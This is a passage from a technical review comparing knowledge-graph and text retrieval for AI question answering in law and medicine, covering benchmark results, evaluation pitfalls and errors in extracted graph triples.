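CLAKG returned at most one article per case, which makes the task easier than a real judgment. In the worked example, a village official had committed bribery and abuse of power. The system returned only Article 385, and Chen, Chen and colleagues counted this as agreement with the court.

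### LegalGraphRAG's three graphs and three agents

In *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict all three parts of the judgment. They argue that a single flat graph mixes the facts of particular cases with general rules, so their system divides 14,049 past cases, 452 articles and 656 official interpretations of those articles among three graphs.

The fact graph links each past case to the articles the court cited and the offence the defendant was convicted of. The ontology graph omits details such as dates and places and describes each case by keywords under four headings: the defendant, the criminal behaviour, the victim and the defendant's state of mind. It connects cases with similar keywords and groups them with the Leiden algorithm, which Microsoft's GraphRAG also uses. The rule graph links each article to its official interpretations and to a checklist of yes-or-no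 questions.

The checklist for Article 266, on fraud, has three items: the defendant fabricated facts or concealed the truth, this led the victim into a mistake, and the victim disposed of property because of that mistake. Someone who lies to a receptionist to get into an office and then takes a laptop would not meet the third item, because nobody handed the laptop over. A similarity search might still retrieve the fraud article because the case involves a lie.

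Three agents, which are language models with different instructions, then work in sequence:

1. The Researcher looks for past cases with similar keywords, then for similar cases within the closest group. It also guesses the likely charges and fetches past cases that ended in them.
2. The Auditor goes through the checklist for every article retrieved. If it decides that an article does not apply, it removes the article along with the cases and charges attached to it.
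3. The Adjudicator reads what is left and writes a judgment with citations.

The Auditor is a language model, so a mistaken "no" can delete the right article and the precedents that would have supported it. The process also takes 46 seconds per case, compared with 11 for HippoRAG2, another graph method.

### Results on CAIL and CMDL

CAIL and CMDL are large public collections of Chinese criminal judgments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took 568 cases from CAIL and 572 from CMDL, favouring rare charges and cases with several charges. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on ordinary cases. All the systems in this table used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The figures show the percentage of charges that were exactly correct.

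| Cases | No retrieval | Text retrieval | LightRAG | HippoRAG2 | LegalGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL, public safety | 31.7 | 31.0 | 20.4 | 34.5 | 42.9 |
| CAIL, economic | 25.8 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| CAIL, social order | 26.3 | 28.1 | 19.0 | 28.8 | 37.6 |
| CAIL, personal rights | 27.6 | 34.5 | 26.9 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| CMDL, public safety | 44.0 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| CMDL, economic | 44.7 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 50.6 | 59.8 |
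| CMDL, social order | 42.7 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| CMDL, personal rights | 53.0 | 49.6 | 43.7 | 62.4 | 70.1 |

These rows are a better guide than the reported overall averages, which do not match the simple means of the categories (49.5% against 51.3% for LegalGraphRAG).

LegalGraphRAG had the highest accuracy in all eight categories, beating text retrieval by 2.7 to 20.5 points. LightRAG was less accurate than text retrieval in every category, although its F1 was higher in three of the CAIL categories. Using a graph therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy than text retrieval, which is consistent with the MedQA results for Microsoft's GraphRAG.

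The text baseline was weak, however, and did worse than the model with no documents in three categories. In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues improved text retrieval by 25.3% by storing articles and past cases separately, with no graph. They did not include that version in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much of LegalGraphRAG's lead comes from its links and how much from separating articles and past cases.

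The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, leave the same doubt. On CAIL, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 33.7% without the layered graph, to 36.9% without the Researcher and to 37.5% without the Auditor. The layered graph made the largest difference, but the researchers say its main advantage is that it separates facts from rules. Removing any one of the Researcher's three searches lowered the score by only 1.6 to 2.4 points. The sampling error on a score from 568 cases is about 2 points, so the value of each search is uncertain.

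With DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B, LegalGraphRAG reached 78.7% overall on CMDL. On CAIL, it still beat text retrieval by 5.5–9.6 points, but its lead over RAPTOR, which searches a tree of summaries, shrank from 4.8–8.3 points with Qwen3-8B to 0.7–4.1 points.

The results are similar for predicting articles. LegalGraphRAG with the small model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 without retrieval by only 0.1 to 2.6 points, depending on the category. This is useful for a court that wants to run a small model on its own computers, but it is weak evidence that a court with access to a strong model needs the graph.

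Prison terms were much harder to predict. LegalGraphRAG gave the exact term in only 14% to 19% of cases, and its average error was 21 to 24 months. For social order offences, plain text retrieval had a smaller average error than LegalGraphRAG (21.7 months against 23.6).

### Wrong articles and unsupported answers

Part of the argument for the Auditor comes from a separate noise test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the correct articles for each CAIL case, then added similarly worded articles that did not apply.

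| Articles in the prompt | Correct charges (%) | Correct articles (%) | Average error in prison term (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 42.8 | 74.7 | 24.3 |
| Plus 2 irrelevant | 34.9 | 57.2 | 27.7 |
| Plus 4 irrelevant | 32.9 | 51.1 | 28.4 |
| Plus 6 irrelevant | 29.8 | 46.8 | 31.7 |

This test used text retrieval rather than LegalGraphRAG, so it shows why a filter would be valuable but not how well the Auditor filters. In the first row, the model got most charges wrong even when it had exactly the right articles and nothing else, so better retrieval of articles could not have fixed those errors.

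The researchers also checked whether each system's correct charges were "traceable", meaning that the system had retrieved the articles that the court applied. Some correct charges were untraceable, presumably because a model can recognise an ordinary theft from its training without seeing the article on theft. LegalGraphRAG produced fewer untraceable correct charges than the systems it was compared with.

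Plain accuracy gives full credit for the right charge even when a judge could not verify it from the articles supplied.

### Do links between provisions help?

CLAKG and LegalGraphRAG both learn from past cases, while a simpler design uses only the structure of the legislation. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, built a graph this way from 58 German federal codes. Their software follows the official numbering, so it doesn't need a language model to extract anything. One kind of link connects each section to its subsections, sentences and numbered items, and another connects a provision to those it cites.

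They took the statement of facts from 12,037 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice and searched for the provisions that the court cited. No language model wrote an answer, so this tests retrieval alone. The score divides the share of cited provisions found among the top five passages by the average passage length:

score = recall × 1,000 / average words per passage

For finding the right section of a code, passages split at numbered items scored 3.25, single sentences 3.20, plain 100-word blocks 1.10, and whole sections 0.85. Splitting the law along its own structure therefore helped, but only when the pieces were small.

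But the formula rewards short passages, and recall was low. A score of 1.10 with 100-word blocks means the search found about 11% of the cited sections. With subsections, which averaged 70.6 words, the score of 1.93 means it found about 14%. Siddig and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the gap between the everyday language of the facts and the abstract language of the codes.

The links themselves added little. Following citations from the retrieved sentences raised the score for finding the right subsection from 2.28 to 2.40, but only when the added text was not counted in the length. When it was counted, every way of following links scored worse than not following them. Adding the whole section around each retrieved subsection produced the largest apparent gain, from 1.36 to 2.13, but the score fell to 0.36 when the added text was counted. The benefit came from where the software split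 the text, and a text retrieval system could split it the same way without a graph.

A Persian benchmark gives a more favourable result. *TUSI* (Karimi, Safayani and Basiri, 2026) links 7,261 articles of Iranian law to each other, to expert commentary and to binding Supreme Court rulings. Its system finds passages by similarity, then adds everything one link away. On questions people had asked lawyers, this increased the share of relevant articles retrieved by up to 8 percentage points, to 41.22% with the best embedding model. The system keeps all the linked material without ranking it, so part of the gain may come from returning more text.

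On about 500 multiple-choice questions from the Iranian bar exam, the gain from the graph almost disappeared. Gemma 3 27B scored 33.0% alone, 36.8% with text retrieval and 37.7% with the graph. The two retrieval methods differed by only four or five questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 57.5% without retrieval, so changing the model raised the score far more than adding the graph.

Kondo, Matsuoka and colleagues (2025) report a much larger advantage in *Capturing Legal Reasoning Paths from Facts to Law in Court Judgments*. Their graph of 648 Japanese administrative judgments links facts to the provisions that courts applied to them. Given one fact, the system finds the three most similar facts in the graph and returns the provisions linked to them. It found 66.7% of the expected provisions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-4o with text retrieval. But the expected provisions came from the same graph,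 so the test partly measures the graph's internal consistency. The researchers hid the tested fact's links but do not mention hiding other facts from the same judgment, which could easily lead to the same provisions.

### Why a legal graph needs dates

Few of these graphs record when a provision was in force, which can cause errors when the law changes, as it did with China's age of criminal responsibility. The NPC Standing Committee's *Amendment XI to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) rewrote Article 17 with effect from 1 March 2021. Before then, according to a presentation by Qi Chen, children under 14 bore no criminal responsibility. The new text, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020), makes children aged 12 and 13 responsible for intentional homicide and certain other grave acts of violence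 if the Supreme People's Procuratorate decides to prosecute.

Suppose that a 13-year-old intentionally killed someone in January 2021 and that a lawyer asks in June 2021 whether the child can be prosecuted. A graph that holds only the current text leads to the new rule and suggests that prosecution is possible. A graph that holds both texts without dates gives the model two contradictory minimum ages. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a common solution, which extends each triple with the period in which it was valid: (s, p, o, [start, end]). The example then becomes:

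| Subject | Relation | Object | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | minimum age for intentional homicide | 14 | until 28 February 2021 |
| Article 17 | minimum age for intentional homicide | 12, if the Procuratorate decides to prosecute | from 1 March 2021 |

The system must also search by the right date. Criminal law does not generally apply a harsher rule to earlier acts, so the right date is that of the killing, January 2021. Searching by that date returns the first row, under which the child cannot be prosecuted. Searching by the date of the question or the trial returns the second row, which gives the wrong answer.

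CLAKG would be vulnerable to this error. It stores the date of each court session but not the date of the offence, and its articles have no dates. Chen, Chen and colleagues used only judgments issued after Amendment XI took effect, so the cases roughly match the text of the articles. But a court sitting in April 2021 could have applied the earlier law to an act committed in 2020.

Dated triples still omit the legislation that made the change, so a lawyer who saw the two rows would know that the minimum age fell but not which law lowered it. *Deterministic Legal Agents* therefore relies on a graph that also links versions of a provision to the legislation that changed it. The design is sensible, but its benefit is unproven. Siddig and colleagues point out that de Martim's dated graph was not evaluated on real court decisions, and they left amendments out of their own graph.

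There is good evidence that legal AI systems struggle with changes in the law. *LawShift*, a benchmark by Han, Yang and colleagues, tested five leading prediction models on 31 types of statutory change and found that they had significant difficulty adapting. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two settled areas of Indian contract law, but only 70% of those on changes made in 2018. Perplexity scored 60% on the changes and Meta AI 50%. Only ten questions covered the changes, but the errors tended to repeat the old rule.

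*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, found that models lost about three times as many points for missing a repeal as for missing an amendment (0.79 against 0.25). Models that searched the law in force when given the option recovered 0.47 points on repealed law and 0.11 on amended law. An up-to-date text collection therefore solves part of the problem without a graph. It would not help in the 13-year-old's case, which depends on a rule no longer in force.

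A benchmark that takes its answers from old judgments can also count a correct answer as an error if the system searches current law. *NitiBench+* warns that such a score reflects both legal reasoning and changes in the statutes, in proportions that shift whenever the legislature changes the law.

### What matching a judgment measures

Even when a prediction benchmark uses the right version of the law, it treats the court's decision as the correct answer. Courts make mistakes, and different judges can reasonably give different sentences for similar conduct. A system is therefore marked right for reproducing a court's error and wrong for reaching a legally better result. LegalGraphRAG's fact graph links every past case to an offence of conviction, so it contains no precedents for acquittal. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a system would recognise an innocent defendant.

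These datasets also give the system facts that nobody has at the start of a trial. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that the "facts" are those the judge accepted after hearing the evidence and arguments, and that they usually become final only with the judgment. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) makes the same criticism of many studies that predict outcomes from text. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), many papers even "predict" the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which contains it.

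In a contested fraud trial, the parties may disagree about whether the defendant lied and whether the victim believed the lie. But if the judge has already found that "the victim, deceived by the defendant, transferred the money", all three items on the fraud checklist are settled, and the Auditor only has to read the sentence correctly. LegalGraphRAG's results therefore concern applying the law to established facts, not deciding what happened. The researchers intend it to assist legal professionals, not to replace judges.

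*JusticeAxis* (2026) comes closer to a court's work. The system starts each case from the evidence and never receives the recorded charge. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three reference judgments for each case: one that follows the court's decision, one that applies the statute rigidly regardless of circumstances, and one that relies on unsupported legal grounds. The benchmark measures which of the three the system's judgment is closest to. This distinguishes rigid application of the statute from unsupported legal reasoning, which an accuracy score would count as the same failure, but the court's decision remains the standard for a good answer.

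## Controlled comparisons with text retrieval

To find out whether the graph itself helps, researchers have to give the same model the same documents and change only how the system searches them. They did this in few of the medical and legal benchmarks. The closest comparisons, none of which is about law, show a small and uncertain gain for hybrid systems on medical questions, larger gains on some questions that link several facts, and very poor results for systems that search only a graph.

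### Patients' questions after surgery

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison most relevant to hospitals. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic built three systems from the same collection of instructions for patients recovering from surgery, and all three used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the answers.

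The text system fetched the eight passages most similar to the question. The graph system used rules to turn the same text into a graph with five kinds of relation, such as "managed with" and "requires escalation to". Its search followed up to two links from the terms in the question, kept at most 16 facts and added the passages those facts came from. The hybrid ran both searches, used the names it found in the graph for a second text search, and gave the model the ten best pieces of evidence.

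The clinical team wrote 250 questions. Most were routine, on subjects such as pain, diet and driving. Another 20 described emergencies, where the right answer is to seek urgent help, and 30 were out of scope ("What is the weather today?"), where the right answer is to decline. Three clinicians marked every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the majority decided. The number of correct answers was as follows:

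| Questions | Graph alone | Text retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (200) | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| Emergency (20) | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Out of scope (30) | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| All (250) | 140 (56.0%) | 237 (94.8%) | 242 (96.8%) |

The hybrid's lead over text retrieval comes from just five questions that it got right and text retrieval got wrong. The reverse never happened. Both systems were right on 237 questions and wrong on eight. McNemar's test, which the researchers used, ignores the questions on which two systems agree. If the systems were equally good, each of the five disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all five going the same way would be:

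p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the researchers compared three pairs of systems, they also multiplied it by three to account for the greater chance of a false positive, which gives 0.188. With only five disagreements, no result could have fallen below 0.05, even before this correction. Falling below it after the correction would have taken at least seven disagreements, all in the hybrid's favour. The result therefore shows neither that the hybrid is better nor that the two systems are equal.

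Three of the five disagreements were on out-of-scope questions. Prabha and colleagues credit correct refusals to a filter that all three systems shared, so the graph probably had little to do with these three disagreements. The other two were among the 200 routine questions. Text retrieval answered 197 of those correctly, which left a graph little room to improve, so harder questions would have made a better test.

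If the hybrid declined to answer and the text system had an answer, a fallback could substitute the text system's answer word for word. The fallback supplied 112 of the 250 answers (44.8%). On those questions the hybrid could not do worse than text retrieval, which partly explains why text retrieval never won a disagreement. The researchers did not test the hybrid without the fallback, so its accuracy on its own is unknown.

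The graph-only system failed mainly because patients' wording differed from the wording in the graph. "Can I have a bath?" did not match the node for shower restrictions, and "my scar is itchy" did not match "wound pruritus". The system gave the model 7.8 passages on average, almost as many as the text system, so it did not fail for lack of text. A graph linked to a standard vocabulary such as SNOMED CT would probably do better, because such vocabularies list synonyms.

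Adding the graph did not fix any of the text system's errors on emergencies. Both systems scored 75% on only 20 questions, so the margin of error is wide. Both missed a hot, swollen, painful leg, which can be a sign of a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. Prabha and colleagues conclude that a clinician must review every answer before a patient sees it.

Even the 95% and 97% scores may overstate how well the systems would perform in real use. The reference answers came from the same documents the systems searched, and 50 of the 250 questions were used to tune the systems. Real patients also make typing errors and raise several concerns in one message.

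### Where graphs help and where text retrieval wins

The Mayo Clinic questions were too easy to show which kinds of question need a graph. *When to use Graphs in RAG* introduces GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark that sorts questions by type. Its medical half uses cancer treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and the other half uses old novels. The researchers generated questions from facts and relations that GPT-4.1 extracted from these texts. Some need a single fact, some need a chain of facts, some ask for a summary, and some are creative tasks, such as retelling events as a news report.

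GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for every system. The accuracy score gives 75% of its weight to factual agreement with a reference answer and 25% to similarity in meaning, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of answers were correct. These are the medical results for text retrieval and four of the eleven graph systems:

| System | Single facts | Complex reasoning | Summaries | Creative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
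| Text retrieval with reranking | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 60.9 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| LightRAG | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG (local search) | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

In reranking, a second model reorders the passages before the system picks the best. HippoRAG2 uses its graph to choose which original passages to fetch, so it stays close to text retrieval. Microsoft's local search retrieves the summaries of small clusters and the neighbours of the entities in the question.

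Three of the graph systems scored about 3 points higher than text retrieval on complex reasoning. Their largest leads, of 5 to 7 points, were on creative tasks, which matter least to a hospital. On single-fact questions, HippoRAG2 led by 1.6 points and the other three scored lower than text retrieval. HippoRAG2's lead may be noise, because two sets of its scores on the same medical questions, both with Qwen2.5-14B, differ by up to 1.5 points.

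On complex reasoning about the novels, HippoRAG2 led by 10.5 points, three times its lead on the guidelines. Related facts may be closer together in guidelines than in novels, which would leave less for a graph to connect.

The medical results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for why graphs help. For complex reasoning, text retrieval found 86.5% of the evidence needed and HippoRAG2 only 77.0%, yet HippoRAG2 gave better answers. In summaries, however, text retrieval's answers covered 78.5% of the reference evidence and HippoRAG2's only 46.1%. Such omissions would be serious if the missing evidence included a contraindication.

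GraphRAG-Bench probably favours graphs somewhat, because every question started as a set of triples. The researchers also left each graph system on its default settings, so the systems gave the model different amounts of text.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) controlled these settings more tightly in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They used passages of about 256 tokens (word fragments) for every system and retrieved ten items by default. Their questions were general, not medical. On Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, text retrieval scored an F1 of 64.8 and HippoRAG2 scored 61.0. On HotPotQA, which requires linking facts, HippoRAG2 led 63.0 to 60.0.

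The results differed much more by question type on a third set, MultiHop-RAG. Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was as follows (in percent):

| Question type | Text retrieval | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's local search | Microsoft's global search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 92.2 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| Comparison | 57.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Time | 30.7 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| No answer in the documents | 96.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 19.3 |
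| All | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |

The gain of about 20 points on questions about time is the best evidence here for using a graph in medicine and law, where the order of events often matters. But the graph systems did worse when the documents held no answer and the model should have said so. Global search, which retrieves summaries of large clusters, handled only 19.3% of these unanswerable questions correctly. A summary of a broad theme can look relevant to almost any question, which may lead the model to answer anyway. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, the overall accuracy of local search with Llama 3.1 70B rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%.

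Han and colleagues also found that the graphs GPT-4o-mini extracted contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotPotQA and 65.5% of those for Natural Questions. A system that searches only such a graph cannot retrieve the missing third. On Natural Questions, triples alone gave an F1 of 34.3. Adding the source text for each triple raised it to 50.3, still far below text retrieval.

Text and graph search tend to fail on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with Microsoft's local graph search, and 11.6% only with text retrieval. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the evidence from both searches beat the best single method by 6.4%. Choosing one method for each question gained only 1.1% but required less computation. Combining the evidence also gave the model more text, which may explain some of the gain.

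### Using the graph's facts without searching the graph

A graph can find evidence that text search missed, or it can restate evidence that the system already has. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) is designed to separate these effects. It uses the same graph in one setup to expand the set of passages and in another to add structured facts to the prompt, keeping the questions and models fixed.

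In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler option of writing the graph's relations into the documents and searching them as ordinary text. Their questions ask for genes, drugs or diseases that meet several conditions, such as a gene involved in both vesicle transport and a particular pathway. The documents describe about 129,000 entities, and a curated graph supplies 8.1 million relations between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 109 questions, which would make each question worth about 0.9 percentage points.

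| Evidence given to the model | First answer correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 61.5 |
| Text descriptions with each entity's relations added | 69.7 |
| Curated graph alone | 13.8 |
| Text descriptions and a search of the curated graph | 64.2 |
| Text descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0 |

The facts in the graph helped more as added text than through graph search. Adding the relations to the text produced nine more correct answers than using the descriptions alone, while adding a graph search produced only three more. Using the graph that software extracted from the descriptions lowered accuracy.

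This suggests that a hospital that already has a curated graph of drugs could, at little cost, add the graph's relations to its text documents. In the adagrasib example, the document on adagrasib would gain the line "strong inhibitor of CYP3A", and the document on simvastatin would gain "sensitive substrate of CYP3A". The question names both drugs, so a text search would probably find both documents, and the model could connect the two facts. But the method adds only relations one link away, so it may fail when the chain runs through an entity that the question does not name.

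The comparison is not quite fair to graph search. The added relations were grouped by type, whereas the graph search returned long lists of triples that repeated the same names. Models often overlook items in the middle of a long prompt, so the lead of six questions over the hybrid could shrink if the triples were better formatted. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues also did not tune every system.

### How the measure can decide the winner

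The choice of metric can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose an answer depends on two passages. A graph system cites 13 passages, including both of the right ones, while a text system cites three, including only one of them. The graph system has higher recall (100% versus 50%), but the text system has higher precision (33% versus 15%) and gives a doctor checking its answer fewer passages to read.

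Researchers reported similar experimental results in August 2026. Their graph system retrieved 68% to 87% of the relevant items but cited 11 to 15 items per answer, of which only 12% to 23% were correct. As questions needed more links, the share of its answers that were faithful to the evidence fell from 74% to 40% on requirements for aircraft software. On Wikipedia passages, however, it rose from 42% to 58%, because the surplus passages were at least on the right topic.

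The same researchers tested how consistently a model judges answers. When they changed only the embedding model used for retrieval, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on faithfulness for 41% of items. Its agreement with its own earlier verdicts was 0.137, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these changes may be correct, since a new embedding model retrieves different evidence and the answer may change. But a ranking based on one judge and one embedding model could easily reverse. Their regulated-field data come from aerospace, so the exact figures may not apply to medicine or law.

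The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its verdict. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two summaries was better, then swapped their order. For text retrieval against Microsoft's local search, the swap changed the verdicts substantially and sometimes reversed the winner. The bias was smaller with GPT-5.4. *GraphContainer* (2026), a platform for comparing graph systems, deals with this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

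The judging criterion also affects the result. With either order, GPT-4o preferred text retrieval for covering the details of the question and Microsoft's global search for giving a broad view. A study could therefore report a win for either method by choosing one of these criteria.

Differences in answer length can make one system look better than another. *RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) compared graph systems with text retrieval on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with short reference answers. The graph system HippoRAG2 led text retrieval by 18.8 points (74.1 against 55.3). But HippoRAG2 gives short answers by default, while the text system's instructions produced long ones, which match a short reference poorly. When the researchers told the text system to give a short, direct answer, HippoRAG2's lead fell to 0.7 points. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-hop questions,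 HippoRAG2 kept a lead of 17.8 points, so answer length does not explain all of its advantage.

HippoRAG2's scores fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points between the two versions of this test, even though its instructions stayed the same. The hybrid's lead in the Mayo Clinic study was 2 points, which is within that range.

Scores from different studies are even less comparable. On the medical single-fact questions in GraphRAG-Bench, LightRAG scored 63.3 in *When to use Graphs in RAG* but about 26 in tests by Komarov and colleagues. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers but different models to build the graph. Komarov and colleagues were also comparing LightRAG with their own system.

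### The case for each method

Supporters of graphs argue that a more complete search is safer. Prabha and colleagues point out that leaving out a single warning sign can harm a patient. In the Mayo Clinic study, the hybrid's context recall was 0.85, against 0.80 for text retrieval, a statistically significant difference.

The hybrid searched the text twice and passed on ten pieces of evidence instead of eight, which might raise recall even without a graph. Better recall also does not guarantee better answers. One of the hybrid set-ups that Chen, Razkenari and colleagues tested retrieved 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model named only 47.9% of them. The entities it missed tended to come later in the prompt. Komarov and colleagues found a similar gap on the medical single-fact questions, where their system retrieved more of the evidence than HippoRAG2 but scored 18 points lower.

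The argument for text retrieval is strongest on precision and simple facts. In the Mayo Clinic study, its context precision was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the hybrid, so it gave the model less irrelevant material. This advantage seems to depend on the graph's design. On complex medical questions in GraphRAG-Bench, the relevance score for retrieved evidence was 86 for text retrieval and 81 for HippoRAG2, but only 43 for LightRAG and 4 for Microsoft's local search. A graph that selects whole passages seems to retrieve much less irrelevant material than one that returns lists of entities and summaries.

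The other main objection to graph retrieval is that it takes more time and computation. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (2025) lists efficiency and easier updates among the advantages of graphs, but measurements do not support efficiency as a general advantage. For MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the text index and 5,560 seconds to build Microsoft's graph. On a benchmark of long documents, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, while text retrieval used 32.9 million. In the Mayo Clinic study, retrieval took 10.7 seconds per question with the hybrid and 4.6 seconds with text.

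A hospital can use the same graph for many questions, which spreads out the work of building it. Some graphs also take little compute to query. In GraphRAG-Bench, HippoRAG2 used 1,020 tokens per medical question, only slightly more than the 954 for text retrieval. Microsoft's local search was faster than text retrieval in Han and colleagues' timings. But guidelines and statutes change, and each change requires extracting and checking new triples.

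*When to use Graphs in RAG* also argues that graphs handle growing collections better, because text search picks up more passages that look relevant but are not. The evidence for this is unreliable. For complex questions about novels, its reported score for text retrieval fell from 58.6 with the smallest collection to 43.2 with the largest. However, all four scores for the smallest collection are identical to those for the medical guidelines, which suggests a copying error. Between the medium and largest collections, the text retrieval score rose slightly, from 41.3 to 43.2.

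On present evidence, text retrieval is the better starting point for questions that one passage can answer. A graph is most worth testing for questions about sequences of events or chains of several facts, as long as the test includes questions the documents cannot answer.

### Newer models and repeated searches

None of these comparisons used a model from late 2026 to write the answers. The Mayo Clinic study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the others used models from 2024. GPT-5.4 was used only to judge answers.

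The effect of using a stronger model is hard to predict. MedGraphRAG's lead over text retrieval shrank with stronger models, but HippoRAG2's average lead on GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions grew from 1.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4.8 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that larger models make better use of linked evidence. Even the 14-billion-parameter model is small, however, so this trend may not continue.

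A model that can search repeatedly might follow a chain of facts, such as the one from adagrasib to simvastatin, without a graph. Han and colleagues tested a method that alternates between retrieving text and reasoning about it. It improved results for most systems, but graph methods still usually did better on MultiHop-RAG, and text retrieval still did better on single-fact questions.

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues tested an agent, a model that decides for itself what to look up next. With text search alone, the agent's first answer was correct for 68.8% of questions, compared with 64.2% for the hybrid with a fixed procedure. Adding graph search lowered the agent's score to 60.6%. The graph search had filled the agent's memory with repeated material. After the researchers removed duplicates and widened the graph search, the agent with graph search scored 64.2%, one question better than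 the 63.3% for a text agent with duplicates removed. The agent with graph search also included more of the correct entities in its answers (80.4% against 74.7%), which would matter to a doctor who needs every drug that interacts with a prescription.

The original text agent used about 237,000 tokens per question and the agent with the graph used 466,000, while the hybrid with a fixed procedure used 49,100. More searching did not always help. When asked why prostate cancer rises in farming areas of California, the text agent searched 13 times, exceeded the model's input limit five times and still found little on the subject.

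## Audits of graphs against their source texts

Better searching cannot make up for a bad graph. Han and colleagues' graphs lacked about a third of the answer entities, and a graph can also contain triples that its sources do not support. Researchers can check for both problems with an audit, which compares a sample of triples with the passages they came from. Few studies report an audit, and their definitions of an error differ so much that the reported error rates range from about 2% to about 60%.

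### How a triple comes to disagree with its source

Hu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of errors. Experts checked 1,888 triples that three language models had extracted from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. They found 859 wrong and sorted them by type:

| Type of error | Share of wrong triples (%) |
|---|---|
| The passage contradicts the triple or does not support it | 58.2 |
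| Wrong, confused or badly delimited entity | 21.1 |
| Imprecise relation | 10.8 |
| Lost condition | 6.6 |
| Subject and object reversed | 3.3 |

Hu and colleagues sampled different groups of triples separately, so 859 out of 1,888 is not the error rate of the whole graph.

Models can extract unsupported relations between two things just because they appear in the same text. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the open model Qwen3-32B to extract a graph from medical papers on diabetes. It produced (diabetes, has method, mammography) from an abstract that mentioned both, although doctors do not use mammography for diabetes. It also misread the names of relations. In the UMLS vocabulary, a "finding site" is a part of the body, but the model wrote (diabetes, has finding site, urban area). Other triples had the right pair in the wrong order. One listed stroke as the cause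 of a paradoxical embolism, a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries, but such a clot can cause a stroke, not result from one.

Entity errors often arise when a model processes one passage at a time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemGraphRAG* (a different system from MedGraphRAG) that such a model can enter the same entity several times under different names, which breaks paths, as with CYP3A and CYP3A4. Merging entities too readily creates false paths, because two diseases that share a node also share treatments in the graph.

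Negation is a particular problem in clinical notes, which record many symptoms that the patient does not have. If the extraction step drops "denies" from "denies chills", the graph wrongly records that the patient has chills. In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026) wrote special rules for such phrases, including one for the misspelling "deneid".

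Wu and colleagues describe three ways that passages can also contradict each other once they become triples. Two triples may be logically incompatible. They may describe different times, as with the two versions of China's age of criminal responsibility. Or they may describe the same thing at different levels of detail, as when one is about diabetes and the other about type 2 diabetes. In the last two cases, both passages may be correct, and the triples conflict only because they omit the date or the subgroup.

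### An exception that disappears

Hu and colleagues' guidelines include advice on giving diuretics to people with hyperuricaemia, a high level of uric acid in the blood that can lead to gout. Condensed into one sentence, the advice is roughly this:

> Use diuretics with caution in patients with hyperuricaemia, except in patients with gout, for whom they are contraindicated.

The graph contains the triple (patients with hyperuricaemia, use with caution, diuretics). The source guideline supports this, but the triple omits its instruction not to use diuretics in patients with gout. People with gout typically have hyperuricaemia too, so the system could show "use with caution" to a doctor asking about a patient with gout. A separate triple about gout could hold the exception, but the retriever would then have to find both.

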